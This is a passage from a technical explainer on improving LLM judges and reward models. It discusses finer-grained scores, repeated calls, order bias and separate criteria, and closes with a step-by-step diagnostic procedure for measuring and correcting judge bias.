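| Repeated evaluation (16 times) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three separate criteria, averaged | 75.2–76.4% for any one | 78.3% |

Finer scores preserve small preferences that rounding would discard, but the researchers point out that such scores add no information about the attempts. In one example, they compared the same correct and failed attempts 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the correct attempt won 12 times and tied 88 times. With probability-weighted averages on the same scale, it won 69 times and lost 31. With 20 levels, it won 77 times and lost 23.

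Across the whole test, the average gap between correct and failed attempts rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 standard deviations as the scores became finer. If the scores followed bell curves, that increase would add less than a point of accuracy, so most of the 4.4-point gain probably came from breaking ties.

Weighted averages can also make a judge less sensitive to order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found smaller differences between the two orders with average scores than with the most probable scores. Some of this reduction is automatic, because averages are less extreme.

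### Averaging noise and adding information

Repeated evaluation reduces only errors that change from one call to the next. With K calls, their variance falls to 1/K of its original value, but errors that recur on every call remain. If we assume normal distributions, the rise from 74.7% to 77.5% implies that random noise made up only about a quarter of the error variance in a single call. Even unlimited repeats would then reach only about 77.7%.

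The J4R judge's accuracy levelled off in the same way. It got 56.9% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders with one verdict per order, 64.1% with a majority vote of nine, and only 64.9% with thirty. OpenAI's o1, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, reached 83.7% with a single verdict per order. It could find evidence that the smaller judge missed even over repeated verdicts.

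Separate criteria can add information because they make the judge check different things. Kwok and colleagues asked whether an attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed errors. Averaging the answers also reduces noise. A test on 200 attempts is too small to show how much each effect contributed to the gain.

Together, the three refinements raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% when the researchers chose among five attempts at each task. That gain is about 38% of what perfect choices would have achieved. To improve further, a judge needs new evidence, such as the result of running the code, a reference answer, or training on correctly labelled examples of the mistakes it misses.

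### A diagnostic procedure

A researcher could work through the following steps, using labelled responses from the policy that the reward model will judge.

1. **Run a pairwise judge in both orders.** Use at least 100 pairs, and repeat some calls without swapping. Calculate H, F, d′ and b, and count same-slot choices for each slot separately, as Zhang and colleagues did. If most favour one slot, add the log-odds from both orders. If they split evenly and unchanged repeats conflict just as often, the cause is noise, so average more calls. If they split evenly but repeats are stable, the bias varies between pairs. Every pair then needs both orders, because subtracting a single b won't help.

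2. **Split the pairs by suspected features.** Compare pairs in which the better response is longer, more heavily formatted or from a certain language model with pairs in which the worse one is. If b is large for a feature, estimate the offset against human labels or controlled rewrites, then check that the correction hasn't penalised good responses.

3. **For a scalar reward model, calculate AUC within each prompt and the spread of scores.** A low AUC means poor discrimination or an offset that step 2 missed. A high AUC with closely spaced scores calls for rescaling, or for an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation. If only the pooled AUC is low, prompt offsets are the likely cause, and they matter only when scores from different prompts compete.

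4. **For a verifier, compare c with the best value for the task.** Move the threshold if they differ, and measure H and F again as the policy changes.

5. **If discrimination is still too low, recover lost information before adding more.** Try finer scores and a few repeats first, because they need no training. If accuracy levels off, use separate criteria, outside evidence or a stronger model.

6. **Test the repair on new pairs.** Report accuracy in each order as well as the share right in both, so that a judge that has merely become consistent doesn't appear to have become more accurate.
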